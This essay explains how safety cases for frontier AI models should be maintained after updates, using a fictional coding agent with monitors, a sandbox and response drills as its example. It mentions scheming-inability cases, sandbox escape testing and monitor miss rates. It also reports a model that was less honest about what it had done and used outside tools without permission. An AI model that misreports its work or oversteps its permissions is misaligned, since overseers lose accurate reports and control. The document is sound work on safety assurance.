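# Which safety evidence to re-establish after a frontier model update

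## Safety cases, their evidence and what a model update changes

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by test results and other evidence, for treating a system as safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965. The practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since 2024, developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, have also taken an interest. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks.

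The developer of a frontier model may retrain it, rewrite its instructions, connect it to new tools or open it to new users. After each change, the existing test results are for a version that is no longer in service. Someone has to work out which of those results still support the claim that the system is safe and which no longer do.

### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) splits a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the top claim, which in the paper's illustration is that the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million per year. Smaller claims together imply the top one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, for instance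 that a model cannot perform a given harmful task. An item of evidence is one result that supports a claim, such as an evaluation score or a report from a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weak points. The argument explains why the result supports the claim.

Safety cases sometimes omit the argument linking their evidence to their claims. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. If the developer never wrote down why a low score on hacking exercises showed the model to be harmless, nobody can check after an update whether the reason still holds. The reason might have been that the exercises were easier than a real attack, so a model that failed them would surely fail the real thing, or that the testers had given the model the best tools then available. Better tools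 would invalidate the second reason but not the first.

The scope of a safety case states the conditions under which its argument holds. Buhl and colleagues want it to list which later changes the case already covers and which require an updated case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends limits that name the model version, the deployment context and the capability thresholds. Feakins and colleagues judge that frontier AI practice has been weak in this area. Safety engineers maintain a case from design to decommissioning, while much of the AI literature treats it as a justification for one deployment decision.

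Engineers often use a fault tree to work out what can go wrong. It is a diagram that starts from one unwanted event at the top and breaks it into simpler failures below, joined by gates. An AND gate passes a failure upward only when every event beneath it happens, and an OR gate passes it upward when any one of them does. For example, a warehouse burns down if a fire starts AND the sprinklers fail, and the sprinklers fail if the pump is broken OR the valve is shut. Suppose the chance of a fire in a given year is 1%, of a broken pump 2% and of a shut valve 3%. If the three are independent, the OR gate gives 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or 4.94%, which is nearly the sum of the two chances. The AND gate multiplies that by 1% and gives about one in two thousand. This multiplication is only right if the failures are independent. An electrical fault that both starts the fire and stops the pump would make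 the true figure far higher. In an AI safety case, the events at the bottom are failures such as "the monitor misses the attack", and their probabilities come from items of evidence.

### Five kinds of evidence

Lee and colleagues sort safety evidence into seven families, mostly by method, from testing and formal proof to expert judgement. When a model is updated, sorting by what each test measured is more useful, because what was measured determines which changes can affect the result.

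A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful when testers try hard to make it. The score depends on both the model and its harness, which is the software around it in the test, made up of prompts, tools, memory and scoring. A behaviour evaluation, which many researchers call an alignment evaluation, measures what the model tends to do when nobody is pushing it, such as whether it deceives its users or oversteps its instructions. A model can have a dangerous skill and never use it, so neither kind of evaluation can replace the other.

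Monitor tests measure how much misbehaviour a monitor catches. The monitor is often a second AI model that reads what the first one writes or does. Its miss rate depends on the model it watches, so a monitor that does well against one model may do badly against its successor. Containment tests check whether a system can escape its environment or reach data it has no permission to access. The containment is ordinary software, but the result also depends on the attacker used in the test, which is sometimes the model itself.

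Response drills rehearse what staff do after an alarm. Lee and colleagues classify tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined failure, as expert judgement. A live drill is closer to a measurement because it can be timed. A drill's result depends mainly on people, rotas and shutdown tools, but a model that works faster can do more damage in the same response time.

### An example: an internal coding agent

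A fictional AI company runs a coding agent on its own software. The agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read the company's code, write changes and run them inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The company's top claim is that the agent will not cause a serious security breach. Real policies have begun to cover such systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, addresses the risk that, in some internal deployments, a model gets around the company's oversight.

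The company holds five items of evidence:

- A capability evaluation, in which testers instruct the agent to break into a replica of the company's network and record how far it gets.
- A containment red-team, in which security engineers, with the agent's help, try to get out of the sandbox.
- A chain-of-thought monitor test. This monitor reads the reasoning that the agent writes down before it acts, and the test measures how many planted cases of misbehaviour it misses.
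- An action monitor test, which measures the same thing for a second monitor that sees only the agent's commands and code changes.
- A response drill, in which staff on call receive a false alarm and have to cut off the agent's access.

The company assumes for the sake of argument that the agent will at some point try to cause a breach, so it has no behaviour evaluation. A breach then happens only if the agent has the skill to cause one, the sandbox fails, and the company does not stop the attempt in time. The company fails to stop it if both monitors miss it or if staff respond too slowly to an alarm. In a fault tree, these three conditions meet at an AND gate at the top. The third condition has an OR gate below it, and below that another AND gate joins the two monitors.

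### What each kind of update leaves alone

Lee and colleagues list model updates, retraining, data refreshes, new scaffolding and new tools among the changes that can invalidate static evidence. Changed safeguards and a wider permitted use can also invalidate it, even though neither changes the model.

| Update | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New pretraining | The weights, and potentially every skill and habit of the model | The sandbox, the monitors' own software, staff procedures, test tasks and scoring rules |
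| Further reinforcement learning (training by reward on an existing model) | Habits, skill at the rewarded tasks, possibly the style of written reasoning | The pretraining behind the model, and everything outside the model |
| Changed prompt or tools | The instructions the model receives and the systems it can reach | The weights |
| Changed safeguards | A monitor, a filter or the sandbox | The weights, and what the model can do with the safeguards off |
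| Wider permitted use | The people, tasks and stakes the system meets | The whole technical system |

A part listed in the right-hand column can stay the same while a result about it goes out of date. If the company trains its coding agent further, the action monitor's code doesn't change, but its miss rate was measured on the old agent and may not hold for the new one. The sandbox has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the old agent was only one of the attackers the red team used.

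A change in one row can also cause a change in another. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could pass requests that triggered its safeguards to a different model, Opus 4.8. A developer who adjusts such a safeguard also changes which model answers some users. Iacono uses "system distance" for changes around the model, in search, memory, routing or reasoning effort, that can together produce a materially different system under the same name.

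A company that builds on someone else's model may not know which row applies to it. Lee and colleagues warn that outside providers can change a model without notice, and public records often do not help. Iacono audited 40 studies of generative AI and found that only seven identified the tested model precisely enough to determine the exact build. He picked the studies for variety, so the count is weak evidence about the field at large. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for auditors to ask model providers, including whether the model card names the exact version that the provider evaluated and whether the provider repeats and republishes the safety evaluation after an update.

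*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a workable starting rule for cases where the change is known. A step of the argument needs re-examining if the update alters its object, conditions or assumptions. Task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow often remain valid. Claims about the model's outputs need new evidence once the model has changed materially.

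### Contradicted evidence and evidence of unknown bearing

Evidence can stop supporting a claim in two ways, which are easy to confuse because "invalidated" covers both. A new result may contradict the old one, as it would if the old coding agent never got past the first defences of the replica network but the new agent got all the way in. Or nobody may have run the test on the new agent, so it is unknown how the old result bears on it. Reynolds calls a claim "defeated" when specific evidence counts against it, and "unresolved" when the relevant evidence is missing or too imprecise.

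If a sound test has defeated a claim, repeating the test will not restore it. The company would have to add a safeguard, restrict the agent's use, or show that the top claim holds without the defeated one. The top claim might still hold, because a breach requires three failures and the agent's skill is only one of them. If a claim is unresolved, the company can run the test again or carry over the old result with a stated reason.

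In both cases the old result remains valid evidence about the system that the testers examined, as Iacono stresses, but it supports a narrower range of conclusions. How much narrower is hard to guess from a version number. Iacono collects OpenAI's reported gains from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, one step within a single family, which range from 5.8 to 15.1 points across four benchmarks. He cautions that the provider comparisons he uses mix changes in the model with changes in prompts, tools and harness, and he declines to derive a general discount for the age of a result.

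Buhl and colleagues start by assuming that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. An unsupported claim is therefore a gap in the safety case, even if the new version looks like the old one and the claim seems likely to hold. Reynolds points out that missing evidence shows that a broad claim lacks support, not that the system is unreliable.

### Why not redo everything

Repeating every test after every change would spare a developer from choosing which evidence to re-establish, but frequent releases make this expensive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

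That figure overstates the pressure on any one company, because it runs across all developers and counts any increase in score, however small. The release dates of a single product line are a better guide. Epoch's table lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, with gaps of roughly ten, ten and six weeks. If a full round of tests, red-teaming and drills took a month, it would have filled most of the last gap. A developer can also change prompts, tools and safeguards between numbered releases. Iacono, writing about research evidence more broadly, judges a full rerun after every release costly, disruptive and often unnecessary, and prefers to match the effort to the sensitivity, stakes and intended reach of each central claim.

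For the old version, a body of evidence E supported the top claim C. After a change, the developer looks for the smallest subset R of E such that fresh results for R, together with the old results for the rest of E, support C for the new version. The size of R is best measured by the effort needed to produce the fresh results, since an automated test and a staff drill take different amounts of work. Each item left out of R needs a reason why its old result still applies, and these reasons are hard to find. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists how far evaluations generalise among the field's open problems. Importance measures, which quantify how much each failure in a fault tree matters to the top event, can help the developer decide where a fresh result would be most useful.

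The developer has to choose R before seeing the fresh results, so the choice is provisional. If one of those results contradicts its claim, the developer has to choose again from a weaker position. C also has to stay fixed throughout. Reynolds warns that an evaluator can rescue a failing claim by narrowing it until it passes. A developer who quietly narrows "serious security breach" to "breach of the production servers" also shrinks R.

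The finished case also mixes results from two versions, which is a harder problem. Reynolds states it as a non-composition principle: good support for each of two steps in an argument does not guarantee good support for the two steps combined. Suppose the company repeats the capability evaluation on its new agent but keeps the old miss rate for the action monitor. Both numbers may be sound, but the fault tree requires the chance that the monitor misses an attack by the new agent, and the old test measured how often it missed attacks by the old one.

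Sometimes even re-establishing all of E is not enough. If the company gives its agent a web browser, the agent gains a way out of the sandbox that the red team never attacked, so the company needs a new test.

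## Which updates trigger a reassessment

The company with the coding agent may change its system dozens of times a month, with changes ranging from a reworded prompt to a new model. It cannot examine every change closely, so it needs a screening rule that quickly sorts updates into those that need no new evidence, those that need some, and those that need a full reassessment. The rule has to rely on information the company can get easily, such as how much computing power went into further training, how long ago the last assessment was, or how the new version scores on an automated benchmark.

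A rule that is too strict wastes a month of testing on a harmless change, but one that is too lax is worse, because the company keeps relying on a result that no longer holds and nothing alerts it to the mistake. Roughly, a rerun is worth its cost c when p × L > c, where p is the chance that the old result is now misleading and L is the loss the company would expect to avoid by finding out. If rerunning the action monitor test costs $20,000 and a wrong miss rate exposes the company to an expected loss of $2 million, the rerun is worthwhile if p is above 1%. Hardly anyone could show that p is lower than that after further training, so the company may as well rerun its cheap automated tests every time. Screening matters most for evidence that is slow and expensive to produce, such as a red team's work or a staff drill.

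### What developers have committed to

Before 2026, Anthropic used both training compute and elapsed time as triggers for reassessment. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has no compute figure in its rules on timing. Elapsed time is still a trigger, but it now applies to the company's models as a group. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it has publicly deployed and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. A new release does not by itself require a new Risk Report.

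Between regular Risk Reports, Anthropic uses its own judgement of capability and risk to decide when to publish a separate analysis. It publishes one when it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also has 30 days to publish one after determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Neither rule defines "significantly" with a number. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests at release, can count as public analysis, so the point of comparison may rise with every release. A series of small updates could then add up to a large gain without any one of them being significant. The regular Risk Report limits how long this can continue, because it covers all public models whether or not they were significant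 updates.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* addresses drift more directly. Meta publishes a preparedness report, which describes a model's severe risks and the measures against them, for any frontier model it has pretrained from scratch. It also publishes one when an update raises cumulative compute substantially above the total for the last version with a published report. Suppose each of eight updates adds 10% to the total. No increase looks substantial compared with the previous version, but the eighth version has used 2.1 times the compute of the last reported one.

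Meta also lists triggers that involve little or no training. It requires a report if new tools, new scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work on long tasks) or new kinds of input materially increase capability in a dangerous area. It requires an update to the existing report after a major incident or a move from closed to open release. Meta also runs a preliminary assessment before trying out a version on a small share of users if that version is reasonably likely to be more capable than its predecessors in dangerous areas.

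Meta judges what to expect from a new model by picking a reference class, a set of comparable models from its own range and from other companies. It compares them on expected capabilities, planned deployment, types of input, intended uses and compute. During development, Meta tracks the new model against its expectations for the class and uses the results to trigger further evaluations. The method depends on how well the chosen features predict danger, and two models that match in compute and purpose can still differ in how readily they deceive a user.

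Google DeepMind relies on a negative test result for a fixed period. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, and its tests have alert thresholds below those levels. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind wrote in its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card that if a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the critical level either.

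That assumption holds only if the gap between the two thresholds is larger than the progress made between tests. If the alert threshold is a score of 45, the critical level is 60 and scores rise by four points a month, a model just under the alert threshold will reach the critical level in just under four months. If scores rise twice as fast, it will take less than two. Progress also comes in jumps, and one as large as the 15.1 points that Iacono cites for GPT-5.6 would cross the whole gap in a single release.

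### What the law adds

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer records a model's risks and its measures against them in a Model Report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restates the duty to update that report if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for considering the risks acceptable "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

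This trigger concerns the reasons for accepting the risk, so it can cover a weakened monitor as well as changed weights. But it is partly circular, because the developer needs a reason to suspect a problem before it checks for one. Reviewing at fixed intervals partly addresses this. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

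The exception for an imminent release could apply often. A developer that released models at the pace of the Claude Opus line would be within 30 days of its next release about half the time. The new model will get its own report, but customers may keep using the old one. The exception for unchanged capabilities is risky for evidence about behaviour, because a model can become less honest without becoming more capable. The general duty to update would still apply, but only if the developer had noticed the change.

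The "similarly safe or safer" exception lets a developer carry over a whole conclusion instead of one result at a time, which saves a lot of work when two versions are nearly alike. However, a new version can be safer in one respect and less safe in another. For example, the coding agent's successor might be worse at hacking but write its reasoning in a clipped style that the chain-of-thought monitor cannot interpret.

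California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. OpenAI also uses its Model Report for this purpose. Replacing a monitor or opening an unchanged model to new users probably would not count as modifying the model. These laws use compute thresholds to define which models they cover, not which updates require a new report, and OpenAI notes that its framework depends on those thresholds. A model above the threshold stays above it however small the next update is.

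### Reviews before a model moves on

A model can also need a reassessment when its weights haven't changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, once a model moves to internal deployment, OpenAI's staff can give it broader access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A sandbox test from the research stage reveals little about a model that can now read the company's messages.

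OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for a similar checkpoint during training, saying developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment.

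OpenAI's proposals are more specific than most triggers about what to test again. OpenAI recommends repeatedly attacking its sandboxes with checkpoints, versions of the model saved partway through training, so that the attacker in the test keeps pace with the model the sandbox has to contain. It also recommends tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stopping work when that rate reaches set levels. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the company is still turning these proposals into a framework.

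New knowledge about an existing model can also be a trigger. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August 2026, it determined that a newer model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. The company had changed its estimate of what Astra could do, and a screening rule that runs only when someone files an update would have missed that change.

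### Reusing results from earlier models

Developers already base safety arguments partly on older models. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. Anthropic bases this claim partly on its experience with its earlier models, which it takes to suggest that such misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. It also cites its experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of the covered models' specific training, and an alignment assessment.

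An update affects these four supports differently. Experience with prior models grows with each release, as long as the new model resembles the old ones. The argument from specific training processes has to be made again whenever the training changes. The alignment assessment is a result about behaviour, so it applies only to the models that Anthropic assessed. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they did, the argument from experience would fail for a model much larger than its predecessors.

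Anthropic's policy partly limits this kind of reuse. The company commits to documenting capability and alignment evaluations, and their results, for each model within a Risk Report's scope. It expects to analyse similar models together to avoid redundancy, but it has to justify each grouping, which in effect means giving a reason for carrying results over. The policy does not define "similar", so readers have to judge each grouping by the reasons given.

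The developer usually makes these judgements alone. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but it checks whether the company followed its procedures, not substantive outcomes. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had decided whether a model was significantly more capable without checking whether the decision was correct. Anthropic must arrange an external review of all or part of a Risk Report if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests one. Otherwise, the policy requires one only if the report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls "highly capable" a very high bar.

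### The case for stating triggers in advance

In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims because it lacks the necessary stealth or situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances). Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful. DeepMind is therefore working to create many of the capabilities that would undermine its safety case.

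For this reason, they recommend that reviewers ask how long a safety case is valid and why. They also want the case to include a sub-argument explaining what observed behaviour would make it invalid. An expiry date alone would depend on a forecast of how fast models improve. Specifying a behaviour, such as a first success on a test of stealth, would let a developer withdraw the case early if the forecast proved wrong.

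A trigger of this kind also needs a clear description of the system, and the reviewers could not find one in the published case. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If DeepMind had extended the model from one team to the whole company, readers could not have told whether that was an update or a use the case already covered.

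### Updates that slip through

The table shows which of three simple triggers would fire for each of five changes the company might make to its coding agent.

| Update | More training compute | Six months elapsed | Higher benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short run of reinforcement learning, three weeks after the last assessment | Unlikely | No | Only if skill rises |
| More time to reason before each action | No | No | Yes, if the benchmark run allows the extra time |
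| A web browser | No | No | Only if the benchmark run includes the browser |
| A cheaper model as the action monitor | No | No | No |
| Access for outside contractors | No | No | No |

Compute is the weakest of the three triggers. OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* (April 2025) reported that advances in reasoning let the company improve models "sometimes without major new training runs". Elapsed time at least limits how long an error can last, but six months is long when new versions appear every six to ten weeks.

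A benchmark is a more relevant trigger, but it can miss a change in behaviour. In September 2026, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes two regressions. The new model was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's researchers found these problems in internal testing. If the company had reassessed only after a gain in capability or a set period of time, it could have carried over GPT-6 Astra's behaviour results to a model that behaved worse.

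OpenAI has since proposed a benchmark trigger for the whole industry. It wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they cross shared capability thresholds, according to A News's *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would therefore miss the kind of update in the second row of the table, and on its own it would also miss those in the last three rows.

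The written policies do better than these simple triggers, though unevenly. Meta's list covers the browser if it materially raises a dangerous capability, and probably covers the contractors, since adding them widens the release. It is less clear how the policies treat a cheaper monitor. Anthropic commits either to keep its safeguards in line with what it described in a Risk Report or to track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in a later Risk Report. Its staff would know about a weaker monitor immediately, but outside readers might not learn of it for months.

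Most of these rules specify when a developer should reassess a model, but not which evidence to redo. A trigger typically leads to "an assessment" or "a report", and the developer chooses what goes into it. Meta has no fixed set of evaluations for its frontier models, but it links some skills to particular tests. For example, once a model reaches a certain standard of coding, Meta would typically evaluate its potential for cyberattacks. OpenAI has an intermediate step. When it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed, it may run "light touch evaluations" to decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. This is close to the three-way sort, but OpenAI does not specify which evaluations it would run or what result would lead to a full assessment.

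OpenAI also commits to documenting its justification for accepting a model's risks, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". It could use these conditions to decide what to redo. The coding-agent company could write such conditions for each item of evidence. The capability evaluation might hold only while the agent has the same weights and tools as in the test. The action monitor's miss rate might hold only while neither the agent nor the monitor changes. The response drill's results might hold only while the staff rota stays the same and the agent works no faster than the company assumed in the drill. If the company then switched to a cheaper monitor, it would break only the condition on the miss rate.

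## Tracing a change to the claims and evidence it affects

Once the coding-agent company has written down the conditions under which each result holds, it can compare them with any change it plans to make and mark the results whose conditions would no longer hold. It can then follow the argument upward from each marked result to every claim that depends on it. Safety engineers call this process change impact analysis. An engineer who swaps a monitor probably knows that its old test result is out of date, but may not know which claims elsewhere in the safety case depend on that result.

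### Damage and recovery

Kelly and McDermid (1999), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, set out a full procedure for tracing a change through a safety case. They drew partly on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who found it hard to recognise which changes mattered, to follow their indirect effects and to justify the response they chose. Assumptions were often left unstated in the safety case, so engineers had to investigate what a change affected.

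Kelly and McDermid start by drawing the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, where claims are goals and items of evidence are solutions. Some arrows link a goal to its support, and others link it to its context, meaning the assumptions, definitions and operating limits under which it is supposed to hold.

The procedure then has five steps. In the first three, the engineer assesses the damage by noticing something that may undermine the safety case, finding the part of the diagram it bears on, and following the arrows to see what else it may affect. In the last two, the engineer chooses a repair and works down from the highest damaged claim until sound evidence supports the argument again.

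Noticing the change can be the hardest part, because some changes happen without anyone making them. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British trains. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking. The assumption that drivers heed the alarm would then be false, even though nobody had altered the train. Similarly, the company's on-call staff could start dismissing alerts if the action monitor raised too many false alarms, and the old drill result would then overstate how quickly they respond.

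A challenge to an item of evidence spreads upward to the claims that evidence supports. A challenge to a claim's context also spreads downward, because everything beneath the claim inherits that context. Suppose the company's top claim assumes that only employees use the agent. If the company then admits outside contractors, an engineer has to look at every claim and result under the top claim, even though no weights, tools or monitors have changed.

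These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They identify everything a change might affect, and the engineer then decides what it does affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each decision that a change has no impact, because a wrong decision can hide further damage. A developer choosing which evidence to re-establish can also use these notes to justify carrying old results over.

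Kelly and McDermid's worked example is a reactor control system that has to respond in under five seconds. An analysis of the code puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing was 2.4 seconds. Someone then discovers a flaw in the tool that produced the analysis. This casts doubt on the 2.7-second claim and possibly on the five-second claim, but the engineer may stop tracing the effects there, because the test result still supports the five-second claim by a wide margin. The engineer could accept a weaker argument, postpone the repair, or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid think rerunning it is probably best. If the rerun gave 2.9 seconds, the engineer would change the 2.7-second claim to 2.9 seconds and leave the five-second claim alone.

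A repair is also a change, so the engineer has to trace its effects too. If the company compensated for a weak monitor by adding a third one with access to the sandbox's files, the third monitor could become a way out of the sandbox, and the engineer would need to re-examine the containment result.

The diagram's arrows link evidence to claims, but they don't show when one result depends on another. The company's fault tree, for instance, uses the monitors' miss rates as inputs. If someone measures a new miss rate and forgets to update the tree, the diagram would not show the mistake. Kelly and McDermid therefore want engineers to use a separate record to resolve these links before tracing a change. They built their method into a software tool because they found that tracing by hand was practical only for trivially simple cases. They adapted the reactor example from published details, so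 it illustrates the method but does not test it on a plant's own history of changes.

### What software can flag

Programmers already use version numbers to work out which parts of a program to rebuild after a change. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, apply the same idea to safety cases. They attach four pieces of information to each item of evidence:

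- its own version number;
- an input manifest, which lists everything that went into producing it and the version of each input;
- the stage of development at which engineers obtained it;
- the clause of a safety standard that requires it, if there is one.

Claims and context notes that refer to a design document also carry that document's version number.

Tracing relies mainly on the manifest, which has the form m = {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₙ, vₙ)}, where each a is an input and each v is the version used. For the company's action monitor test, it might list agent weights 4, agent tools 7, monitor 2, planted attacks 3 and scoring rule 1. Software flags the test as out of date if the current version of any input is higher than the version in the manifest, as happens when the company puts agent weights 5 into service. Taken literally, this check would miss a return to an older model, which is a common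 response to a bad release. Flagging any mismatch would be safer.

Software can also find places where one argument cites two versions of the same result, and it can list every item that used an old version of a given input. If engineers also record what went into each input, the software can follow indirect links. In an example from Jaradat and colleagues, tests of a component's reliability feed an analysis of how the system's parts can fail, and that analysis feeds a fault tree. The software would flag the fault tree after new reliability tests. This covers the links that Kelly and McDermid left to a separate record.

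Jaradat and colleagues illustrate the method with a fuel-level monitor for heavy road vehicles, which lose power to the steering and brakes when they run out of fuel. They had used a model checker, a program that explores the states a design can reach, to show that the monitor's software would not get stuck. They then imagine an engineer merging two of the software's five parts and recording a new version of the architecture. An automated tool could flag the old analysis and a claim that refers to the old architecture, because the claim might describe a part that no longer exists.

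A flag only means that a result is older than something it depended on. Engineers still have to judge whether the result supports its claim, whether the argument covers any new safety requirements and whether its logic holds. They also decide what goes into the manifest, and software cannot flag a dependency that nobody listed. It also cannot flag a change that an outside provider makes to a model without changing its version number. Jaradat and colleagues had not implemented or evaluated these checks when they published them.

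Later methods sort the parts of a safety case into finer categories. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that takes the old system, the changed system and the links between the system and its safety case. The algorithm traces how the change spreads through the system, then through the argument. It labels each element "revise", "recheck" or "reuse", and the developer can carry over any evidence labelled "reuse".

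*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger et al., 2025) covers products that come in many configurations. A product with n optional features can have up to 2ⁿ versions, so an agent with ten optional tools could run in 1,024 configurations. The paper presents software that keeps one safety case for the whole family and identifies which configurations a change affects, and demonstrates it on a family of medical devices. However, the method relies on precise models of the product, such as a map of every state a device can enter, and AI developers have nothing comparable for a large language model.

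### Versions made for AI

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, a December 2024 paper led by Carmen Cârlan, proposes a partly automated method for revising a safety case as an AI system changes. According to Lee and colleagues, the method links claims to the system's current state through "checkable safety arguments" and safety performance indicators. An argument is checkable if a developer writes it precisely enough for software to test whether it still matches other records of the system. For example, the software would report a conflict if the safety case listed seven tools for an agent and the configuration file listed eight.

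A safety performance indicator is a measurement that a developer keeps taking while the system is in use, with limits fixed in advance. The company could plant a few attacks every week and track the share that the action monitor catches. If the share fell below the limit, the company would have to re-examine its claim about the monitor, even if nobody had recorded a change. Indicators can therefore reveal drift that doesn't show up in version numbers, as happened with the train buzzer.

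Indicators are of limited use for deciding which evidence to re-establish before an update, because they reveal a problem only once the new version is running. They also provide little evidence about rare events, since the company would expect a week without a breach whether the yearly risk was 1% or 0.01%. Indicators are still uncommon in research on safety cases. Of the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, at most a tenth linked claims to monitoring during operation and to decisions by the people in charge.

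The 2024 paper demonstrated its system on a template for a cyber safety case. This shows how the parts fit together but doesn't test the system on a series of real updates.

Lee and colleagues offer an outline of their own for systems that keep changing, the continuous-evolution pattern. Its top claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a named update. Three arguments support the claim:

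- the developer followed a formal procedure for making changes and, if necessary, undoing them;
- the new version is not statistically significantly worse than the previous one, or another comparison system, on safety benchmarks;
- safety performance indicators have stayed within limits set in advance.

The evidence has to be dated and linked automatically to earlier versions, and an audit trail has to show who approved the revised case.

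The second argument is too easy to satisfy. Suppose the action monitor missed 5 of 100 planted attacks by the old agent and misses 10 of 100 by the new one. Its observed miss rate has doubled, but if the true rates were equal, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so the increase is not significant by the usual 5% standard. A smaller test makes it easier for a bad update to pass. A developer should instead decide in advance how much worse the new version may be, and show with reasonable confidence that it stays within that margin. Lee and colleagues use this stricter standard in another of their patterns, which compares a system with an existing one when nobody knows the right answers.

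They applied that other pattern to an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts, testing it on 200 synthetic bids. The continuous-evolution pattern has only been outlined. It also compares whole versions, so a developer who sees a benchmark score drop can't tell which claims the drop weakens unless someone has already linked that benchmark to a claim.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, begins with the ways a system can cause harm. Engineers use STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, in aviation, rail and other hazardous industries. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then map which people and programs control which parts of the system. For each control action, such as shutting down a deployment, they ask whether harm could follow if the action were not taken,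 were taken wrongly, came at the wrong time or lasted the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action.

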